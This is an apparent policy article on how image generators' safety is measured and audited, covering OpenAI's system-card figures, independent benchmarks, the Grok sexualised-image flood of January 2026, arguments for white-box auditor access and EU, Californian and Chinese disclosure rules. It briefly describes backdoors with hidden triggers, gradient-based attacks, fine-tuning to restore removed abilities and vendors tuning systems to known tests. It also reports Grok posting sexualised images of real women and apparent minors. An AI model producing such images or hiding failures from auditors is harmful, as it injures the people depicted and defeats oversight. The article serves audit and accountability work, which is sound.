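OpenAI says the thinking mode made fewer violating pictures because it learned to turn harmful requests into safe ones. This may also explain the filters' lower recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that instant mode draws 200 obviously violating pictures and 20 subtle ones. If the filters catch 98 per cent of the obvious ones and 70 per cent of the subtle ones, they catch 210 of 220, or 95 per cent. If thinking mode makes 150 of the obvious ones harmless, the same filters catch 63 of the remaining 70, or 90 per cent. Recall falls although the filters are no worse, and 7 violating pictures get through instead of 10. The card doesn't report how subtle the remaining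 pictures were, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

If the filters failed altogether, the thinking mode would be much safer than the other mode, producing violating pictures on about 7 per cent of these prompts instead of 22. It would seem less safe to someone who judged the two modes by their filters alone.

The figures also show why OpenAI runs two checks. The checks fail almost independently, so the prompt check catches many of the violating pictures that the image check misses. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures and the prompt check caught 60 of them (69 per cent), compared with 77 per cent of all violating pictures. In thinking mode, the image check missed 107 and the prompt check caught 49 of them (46 per cent), compared with 48 per cent of all violating pictures.

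The 0.87 per cent failure rate applies to hostile prompts chosen by OpenAI, not to ordinary use. Even a small rate matters when the company's users make 4 billion pictures a week. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, and 0.87 per cent of those led to a violating picture, users would see about 3,500 of them a week. The card doesn't include the actual share of such requests.

The card also omits how often the filters block harmless pictures. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, a developer complained of requesting six pictures through the developer service and receiving none, though the same prompts worked in ChatGPT. One complaint can't establish a rate. The error message listed "output" as the stage that blocked the request and "sexual" as the category, so developers can sometimes find out which layer stopped a picture.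 When a harmful picture gets through, they get no message identifying the layer that should have stopped it.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

In September 2026 OpenAI tested both Images 2.5 models and Images 2.0 on the same set of hostile prompts.

| Model | Violating picture shown | Blocked | Safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 21.9% | 77.0% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 19.2% | 79.4% |
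| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 23.1% | 75.2% |

None of the differences in the share of violating pictures shown is statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish whether the newer models are more or less safe than the older ones.

Readers can compare models within one of OpenAI's system cards, but they can't use successive cards to track one product over time. The reported rate at which unsafe images got past Images 2.0's safeguards was almost twice as high in the newer card as in the April one, where it was below 0.9 per cent. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the filters between the two tests, and it warns that the new results apply only to a fixed test set and to the configurations it evaluated.

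The products rely on blocking more for some categories of prompt than for others. Sunburst returned a safe picture in 10.4 per cent of attempts with sexual prompts, and the filters blocked 89.1 per cent. With political prompts, it returned a safe picture in 90.4 per cent of attempts, and the filters blocked 9.2 per cent. If the filters failed, it would probably matter far more for sexual images, although some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

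Some categories are very small. Neither new model showed any violating extremist pictures, while Images 2.0 had a violation rate of 2.56 per cent. These percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, where one picture is 2.56 per cent. Zero failures in 39 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7 per cent.

OpenAI has also published a system card for Images 2.6, the version that introduced animated GIFs. Animations are harder for an output filter to judge than still images, because frames that look harmless individually can form a harmful sequence. A filter's recall on still images is therefore not a reliable measure of its recall on animations.

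### Biological risk

OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images after a bioweapons expert judged that a few infographics from Images 2.0 might help a novice. Its reasoning monitor applies the policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures and reported, without giving figures, that its recall and precision (the share of flagged pictures that violate the policy) were comparable to those of its text safeguards.

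For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it already used for language models. The image model had to write its working and final answer inside a picture, and the company graded only the answer. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but the company kept the stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.

The expert judged whether a picture could help someone carry out a harmful task, while the later test measured what the model could work out for itself. A model might do badly on difficult biology questions and still turn a procedure that someone else supplies into a clear diagram, so the 2.5 result doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

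### What outsiders cannot repeat

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests because the company has not published the prompts or the grader. If the grader misses some kind of harm, pictures containing it count as safe and raise the reported safety rate. The grader and the filters both apply OpenAI's policies, so they could easily miss the same harms. An outside panel could check for this by labelling a random sample of the pictures, without learning anything about the generator's design.

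Outsiders also can't switch off the filters to see what the generator would produce alone, as researchers can with open models. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), researchers disabled every external safety mechanism on a group of diffusion models and on five models that combine language and image generation, and collected 82,880 prompt-image pairs. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate diffusion from autoregression, because one of the five, BAGEL, generates images by flow matching.

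Without the filters, models of the same family can differ greatly in how often they produce risky pictures. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards inside generators, gives results for five open models that it classes as latent diffusion models. Depending on the model, an automated judge flagged 30.5 to 76.9 per cent of pictures as risky on the same pornographic prompts, and 71.7 to 91.0 per cent on prompts for gore. The paper cautions that these numbers can't separate the effects of training-data filters, architecture and the judge's errors.

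Training data probably explains some of this variation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examines how unsafe images in the training set affect a model's output, and releases its trained models and safety labels for widely used image datasets. Testers of a closed product can see the unsafe images it produces but cannot trace them to the training data.

### Independent benchmarks

Outsiders can still compare finished products. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. They sent each one 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories, including violence, hate and intellectual property. When a generator returned a picture, they used a trained classifier to check whether it was harmful.

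Both products refused about 21 per cent of the prompts, but Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result (a refusal or a harmless picture) 52 per cent of the time and Seedream 40 per cent. The report's summary gives 60 and 48 per cent without explaining the discrepancy. The two products would have looked equally safe if only refusals had been counted. Nano Banana Pro more often returned a softened picture instead of refusing, which is similar to what OpenAI trained its thinking mode to do.

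Seedream sometimes drew distorted or abstract bodies in response to sexual prompts, and Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that unsafe concepts remain in the model's latent space. That could be true, but a rewritten prompt or gaps in the training data could produce similar pictures. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the pictures alone, but with access to the weights they could look for the concept in the model's activations.

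Most benchmarks focus on pictures that are shocking to look at. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers pictures that look ordinary but serve a harmful purpose, such as a forged record, a fake official notice or a diagram of a dangerous procedure. The researchers sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 commercial generators. Three multimodal models scored each result from 1 to 5 on how fully it contained the harmful content and how usable it was for the harmful purpose. These scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 pictures. The table shows five of the generators.

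| Generator | Requests refused | Pictures scoring above 4 for harmful content | Average usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 94.62% | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 85.56% | 4.06 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 78.62% | 4.18 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 38.44% | 3.73 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 16.62% | 3.46 |

GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, refused more requests than any other generator in the study but produced the most complete harmful pictures. The abilities that make it useful, such as rendering accurate text and tidy layouts, also make its forgeries more convincing. Wan 2.7 Image refused almost nothing but did less harm by this measure because it followed the prompts less well. Evaluators can observe these differences without knowing how either model works.

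These results don't contradict OpenAI's figure of 99 per cent safe outputs, though they look very different, because the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of harm. A vendor may allow some requests that Zhu and colleagues count as harmful, such as one for a fake bank statement, which a film crew might need. The study shows how much a safety rate depends on who decides what counts as unsafe.

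Zhu and colleagues also ran safety detectors on 500 of the harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds. Five purpose-built detectors caught between 1.6 and 44.0 per cent of the harmful pictures. Two of them came from the LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma series, which *No Safe Dose* also uses to measure unsafe output, so rates from such classifiers mostly reflect openly shocking content. GPT-5.4, a general language model, caught 62.6 per cent when it judged the pictures by a broad safety policy. When it checked specific conditions for each kind of harmful purpose, it caught 90.8 per cent and flagged none of the harmless pictures. The researchers had built this method around the benchmark's five purposes, so it might do less well on other kinds of harm. A vendor could adopt it without changing the generator.

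Bias can also be tested without access to a generator's internals. *T2ISafety* (Li, 2025), the benchmark that supplied Ma and colleagues' prompts, includes prompts on fairness and privacy as well as harmful content. A simple bias test is to generate 100 pictures of "a doctor" and count how many appear to show women. If 20 do, the generator's true share for that prompt is probably between 13 and 29 per cent.

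The cause of a biased result is harder to find, because a vendor can change the mix of people in its images without retraining the generator. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a system-level change that made DALL·E 2 show a wider range of people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Google blamed tuning meant to show a range of people, which didn't account for prompts where a range made no sense. The generator was Imagen 2, a diffusion model, but an autoregressive model could have made the same mistake with the same tuning.

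### The Grok flood of January 2026

Public failures show what users actually ask for, unlike benchmarks, whose prompts are chosen by researchers. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, often to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* on 5 January 2026, after analysing more than 20,000 pictures and 50,000 user requests. It found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of the pictures, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model estimated that the people in 2 per cent of the pictures were 18 or younger. The group's *Flash Report* describes a manual check of 100 pictures, which confirmed the figures on clothing and gender.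 The group also reviewed the pictures of apparent minors and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million pictures Grok had posted in nine days and estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok had posted over 11 days and used AI to help sort them.

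The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled pictures, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The group judged that 101 of the pictures probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338. The random error on the 65 per cent figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children depends on a small count, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to that error.

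TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh estimated a still higher share, 85 per cent. The estimates differ partly because the New York Times counted only women, the CCDH included men and children, and AI Forensics counted clothing instead of sexual content. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether anyone had consented. Its total is therefore not a count of non-consensual pictures. Every estimate still implies a very large number of images, and the safeguards had plainly failed.

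This kind of measurement works only while the pictures are public, so nobody outside the company could count what people made in private with the Grok app. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes that X had blocked the group's research on sexual images made without consent.

X responded by limiting the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January, and it added further blocks a few days later. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X then stopped altering pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also promised to stop Grok from generating new pictures of real people in such clothing wherever those pictures are illegal. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in pictures. The app and the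 X account probably used the same generator, in which case the difference came entirely from the rules around it.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect people in the UK from illegal content. On 15 January it welcomed X's new measures but kept the investigation open. The following month, Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained the limits on how the Act applies to AI chatbots. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. Other countries, including India, Malaysia and the United States, also began investigations.

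The public learned little about what had gone wrong inside the company. X answered Ofcom's first questions by the deadline of 9 January, but Ofcom refused a freedom-of-information request for the response. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's reply to another request early in its investigation, confirmed that the regulator had not yet issued a notice of contravention to X or xAI.

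The architecture of Grok's generator seems to have played no part in the failure. xAI had called its Aurora model autoregressive a year earlier, but knowing this didn't help anyone foresee the problem. People have used apps to undress women in photographs since about 2019, when the best-known one, DeepNude, ran on a generative adversarial network, and diffusion models can do it too. Grok differed mainly in its permissive rules and its place on a large social network, where anyone could make a request under somebody else's photograph and publish the result at once. The duties that Ofcom investigated apply to the platform whichever generator it uses.

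### One failure rate, several possible causes

A well-designed black-box test measures how often a product, with its filters and settings at the time, produces harmful output on a given set of prompts. Most users and regulators need to know this first. The test can't explain the result, because very different systems can have the same failure rate. Suppose one generator makes violating pictures on 20 per cent of the prompts and its filters miss 5 per cent of them, while another makes them on 2 per cent and its filters miss half. Both products show a violating picture on 1 per cent of the prompts. If someone stole the weights and ran the models without filters, the first would produce violating pictures ten times as often as the second on those prompts.

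OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 report the share of violating pictures and the recall of the filters separately, which makes them more useful than a single safety rate. A tester without inside access could not have worked out these figures. Learning that the generator was autoregressive would not help, because the tester could not infer either figure from the name of the architecture family.

A vendor can update a filter, a prompt rewriter or the generator without announcing it or changing the product's name, so earlier test results may describe a version no longer in use. X announced its new rules for Grok, so researchers knew when to test again. Without an announcement, they would have to send the same prompts at regular intervals to detect a change.

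A tester needs about 2,300 pictures on each of two dates to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tester also has to keep the account type and moderation setting the same, because the developer service and ChatGPT can treat identical prompts differently. Even a clear rise would not show which component had changed. A dated log of changes to the generator and its filters would help identify the component far more than the name of the architecture would.

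## Arguments and laws on showing evaluators the architecture

A vendor can publish a log of changes without showing anyone the inside of its generator. Researchers who study AI audits, which are structured examinations of a system's risks, often ask for much more. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make a detailed case for it. They discuss AI systems in general, but their argument also applies to image generators:

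1. A rigorous assessment has to explain the failures it finds and put a limit on those it has not tested for.
2. Both tasks require knowledge of the system's internals.
3. Outside evaluators of closed generators lack that knowledge.
4. Their assessments are therefore weaker than they could be.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But it leaves open what a vendor should disclose, and to whom.

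### The limits of testing the product

Some people argue that evaluators should test the finished product and not examine its design, because harm occurs when a picture reaches somebody. Google went further in 2021, when it was lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

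*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, argues more carefully that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Black-box tests work on any design and carry less risk than deeper access. They were enough to show that Grok was producing sexualised pictures in large numbers. The paper also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

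Product tests are worst at finding rare failures that somebody can trigger on purpose. Suppose a generator has a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular phrase, and the phrase occurs by chance in one request in a billion. A tester who sends a million random requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. At OpenAI's rate of 4 billion pictures a week, users would trigger it by accident about four times a week, and an attacker who knew the phrase could trigger it every time.

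White-box access gives evaluators better ways to search for such failures. Gradients show how the output would change if each input number changed slightly, so an evaluator can adjust an uploaded photograph step by step until the generator fails. Casper and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks on vision systems work much better than unguided searches. Text is harder to attack this way because words cannot change by tiny amounts. Discrete image tokens cause a similar difficulty because each draw from the codebook interrupts the gradients. Most diffusion models avoid this problem because they work with continuous numbers throughout. Evaluators therefore need somewhat different tools for the two families, and they can see which to use if they have the code and weights.

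Evaluators with the weights can also fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further on a few new examples). If a vendor has removed a generator's ability to produce nudity, fine-tuning would show how easily someone who stole the weights could restore it, which tests on the finished product can't measure.

Even white-box access may not let an evaluator put a firm limit on untested failures. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If classifiers could not detect a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than a set of unbiased answers. But the classifiers might be too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large networks remains an open challenge. The second premise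 is therefore more convincing about explaining failures than about putting a limit on untested ones.

The claim that outsiders lack inside knowledge is better supported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to leading AI systems often goes no further than black-box queries and still depends on the developer's discretion. It describes access to model internals, source code, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

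### Naming the family and opening the model

The argument supports giving evaluators access to the model, which is very different from announcing whether it uses diffusion or autoregression. Critics of disclosure are largely right that the architecture's name adds little without the weights.

The word "architecture" causes part of the confusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the architecture in white-box access, along with the weights and activations. Casper and colleagues put documentation, source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. They note that a high-level summary such as a model card is less informative than full documentation. A one-word family name is even less informative, though a few sentences about the design would help evaluators choose stand-in models.

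Training data can reveal more serious problems. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets, which found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Evaluators would not have found this content by learning that a model trained on the data used diffusion.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a middle level of access, called grey-box access. It lets evaluators see the responses of safety classifiers and some internal values, including log-probabilities, and fine-tune the model on their own data. For an image product, the classifier responses would show which filter had blocked a picture. The log-probabilities would let evaluators run the strongest membership tests on a generator that uses discrete tokens. The vendor could provide both without handing over the weights.

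### Protecting what evaluators see

The risk of helping imitators and attackers is greatest with the weights, which would let a thief run the generator without its filters. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to let auditors study a model without taking it away:

- **Remote analysis.** Auditors run their own programs on the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy its parameters. Some outputs could still help them reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to challenge particular requests.
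- **Mock models.** Auditors develop their tests on a substitute model and substitute data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones.
- **Secure rooms.** Auditors work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, inspect nuclear facilities on site.
- **Legal duties.** Auditors accept rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

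Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable with that of existing practices. A developer's own staff may even pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

With the mock-model approach, an auditor could use the name of a closed generator's architecture family to choose an open generator for preparing tests. The tests would transfer only if the two designs were similar enough. The vendor could tell the auditor in confidence which design to use.

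If vetted evaluators can see everything, there is a good case for not publishing the weights, but a weaker one for withholding a short description of the design. Vendors often choose their own evaluators, and other researchers get no access. Readers also find it hard to check a result that depends on private access.

Part of the remedy is for auditors to disclose their access and methods, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A finding that a generator "cannot produce nudity" is much more convincing if the auditor fine-tuned the generator than if they only sent it 300 prompts.

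*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is necessary but not enough, because developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. An image vendor might then have to explain whether its safety rate counts a fake bank statement as a violation.

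### Who needs which information

A vendor can disclose the model's family, its full design, the training data, the weights or a log of changes to the public, or only to customers, vetted evaluators or regulators. The table gives a suggested combination of information and audience for each safety question.

| Safety question | Useful information | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the product show harmful pictures? | log of changes, to show which version a test covers | public |
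| Did an update change the failure rate? | log of changes to the generator and filters | public |
| Which open models are reasonable stand-ins? | family and main points of the design | public, or vetted evaluators in confidence |
| Will an app built on the generator inherit its weaknesses? | family, relevant design details, log of changes | customers |
| What would the generator draw without filters? | weights, or remote access with the filters off | vetted evaluators |
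| Could someone restore a removed subject? | full design and weights | vetted evaluators |
| Did the training data include illegal or private pictures? | training data | regulators and bodies authorised to handle it |
| Has the vendor told the authorities the truth? | potentially all five kinds | regulators |

The family name alone answers none of these questions. Even customers and testers choosing stand-in models need finer details.

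Training data needs special care because giving a dataset to more people could spread private photographs. The dataset could also contain images of child sexual abuse, which are a crime to possess in many countries, even for a well-meaning researcher.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires AI providers to give different information to different groups. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and inform downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on their models. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex XII*, a page of its online guide to the Act, lists the information for downstream providers. Both lists include "the architecture and number of parameters".

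Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code, specifies who should receive each item. "On request" in the table means that the provider discloses the item only if the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, asks for it.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
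|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, about 20 words | on request | on request | yes |
| Design specifications, about 100 words | on request | on request | no |
| Number of parameters | exact figure, on request | range, on request | range |
| Training process, about 400 words | on request | on request | no |
| General types of data source | on request | on request | yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data, such as child abuse material | on request | on request | no |

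The form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example of a description. A downstream provider could not learn from this whether an image generator uses diffusion or autoregression, since transformers can be used for both. The longer description of the design could include that information, but the form reserves it for the authorities.

None of these rules makes the architecture public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) only encourages companies to consider publishing the information. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary for their work, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets. Confidentiality safeguards also cover the information that downstream providers receive.

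Under the code, a downstream provider can still ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and should normally receive it within 14 days. Companies must also update their documentation and keep earlier versions for ten years after they put the model on the market, so an authority investigating an old failure could check what the company had written about the version that failed.

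These duties also weaken the case for keeping a generator's architecture family secret. If every company that builds on a generator can learn its basic architecture, a determined competitor has a fair chance of finding out too. Confidentiality rules would mainly stop recipients from telling the public.

### Which image generators the Act covers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, described in its *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. An image generator can therefore qualify even if it produces nothing else. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that lack generality. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

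A rough calculation shows how low this threshold is. By a common rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 12 billion parameters, like FLUX.1, and 4,096 positions per picture would need:

6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 4,096 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per picture

It would pass 10²³ after about 340 million training pictures, counting repeats. NVIDIA trained its open autoregressive generator on about 374 million captioned pictures, so the leading commercial models very probably qualify.

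Models with systemic risk carry extra duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The 12-billion-parameter generator would need to train on about 34 billion pictures to reach it.

A generator's design could therefore affect its legal status. The threshold is cumulative, so if a generator is built into a large language model, the language model's training would probably count towards it. A separate generator might stay below the threshold. OpenAI described GPT-4o's generator as part of the language model, but outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of Images 2.0.

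Architecture also matters under the code's rules on outside evaluation of systemic-risk models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can skip outside evaluation if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and similar architecture is one of the factors considered. A company that has rebuilt its generator from scratch, as OpenAI says it did for Images 2.0, would find this exemption harder to claim.

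The Act gives models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers GPT-4o's generator but not Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Some open models are exempt from the documentation duties if their licence is truly free and their weights and architecture are public. Researchers can inspect NVIDIA's autoregressive generator, but it probably wouldn't qualify because its licence forbids commercial use.

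### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to escalate: the AI Office can request documents, then evaluate a model, then demand corrective measures. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but in serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

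*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it when evaluating the model. The Commission can also request permission to inspect and alter the system's state while using it. This access can match that of the provider's own employees, but it must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The regulation is also meant to stop developers from adapting their models to the test. Where necessary, the Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of the provider and keep the provider's business secrets confidential. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

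This is close to the vetted access that Casper and colleagues recommend, except that the regulator chooses the evaluators. It doesn't give ordinary researchers a right to inspect a generator's internals. People who work with model providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and downstream providers have their own reporting channel, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. A company that builds on a closed generator could use that channel to complain if it can't get the required description of the generator's architecture.

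The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent theft and what access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data.

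Some of those companies may make image generators. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, looked for the summaries that the Act requires and gives its early August count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 max among the models whose summaries the lab couldn't find. The Commission didn't name the companies it contacted, so the tracker doesn't establish that Google or Black Forest Labs received a request.

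Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 17 March, covers its family of image and video models. Its publication is a sign that an image company accepts the Act's transparency rules. But the required summary is about training content, so publishing one doesn't oblige Midjourney to reveal its architecture.

By early December 2026, no public report described the Commission using these powers to examine an image generator's architecture. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month, but they would concern AI agents that hacked other firms. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in those cases. The Act's definition excludes models used for research or development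 before they reach the market. A similar dispute could arise if the Commission wanted to inspect an image generator before launch.

The Commission has instead pursued Grok's images under the Digital Services Act. It opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission ask very large platforms to explain how their algorithmic systems are designed and how they work. The Commission could therefore ask X how Grok's generator works without relying on the AI Act.

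Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. An authority could establish from a system's outputs that it produces such material, but might need inside access to decide whether the provider's safeguards were adequate.

### California and China

California requires developers to make more information public than the EU does, but to disclose less about architecture. SB 53, its law on frontier models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When developers release such a model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and the kinds of output it produces. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators.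 Developers don't have to name the architecture, and they can withhold trade secrets.

Further training counts towards the SB 53 threshold, but the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains. A stand-alone image generator may well fall below the threshold, though one built into a leading language model could exceed it.

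AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no such threshold. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information. The summary could help an artist decide whether to investigate further, but the law doesn't require developers to list individual pictures.

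California's provenance law, SB 942, is more directly useful to people who test images. Under a 2025 amendment, it takes effect on 2 August 2026. Providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free tool for detecting images from their own systems. They must also embed a hidden disclosure that includes the system's name and version number, where this is technically feasible and reasonable. The version number would help testers notice some updates, though a vendor could change a filter without changing the number.

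China relies more on filing with the authorities. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, providers of services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. When officials inspect a service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A regulator could therefore learn whether a generator uses diffusion or autoregression without making the answer public.

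China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover algorithms that generate content, require providers to publicise the algorithms' basic principles and main operating mechanisms. This comes closer to public disclosure of the architecture than the European or Californian rules do, but the wording doesn't specifically require providers to name the architecture family, so a vague description could leave outsiders no better informed.

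Since September 2025, separate labelling rules in China have required visible labels on many generated images, as well as metadata that includes the service provider's name or code. Like California's provenance law, they apply to both diffusion and autoregressive generators. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the rules are more relevant to domestic products such as ByteDance's Seedream than to Images 2.0.
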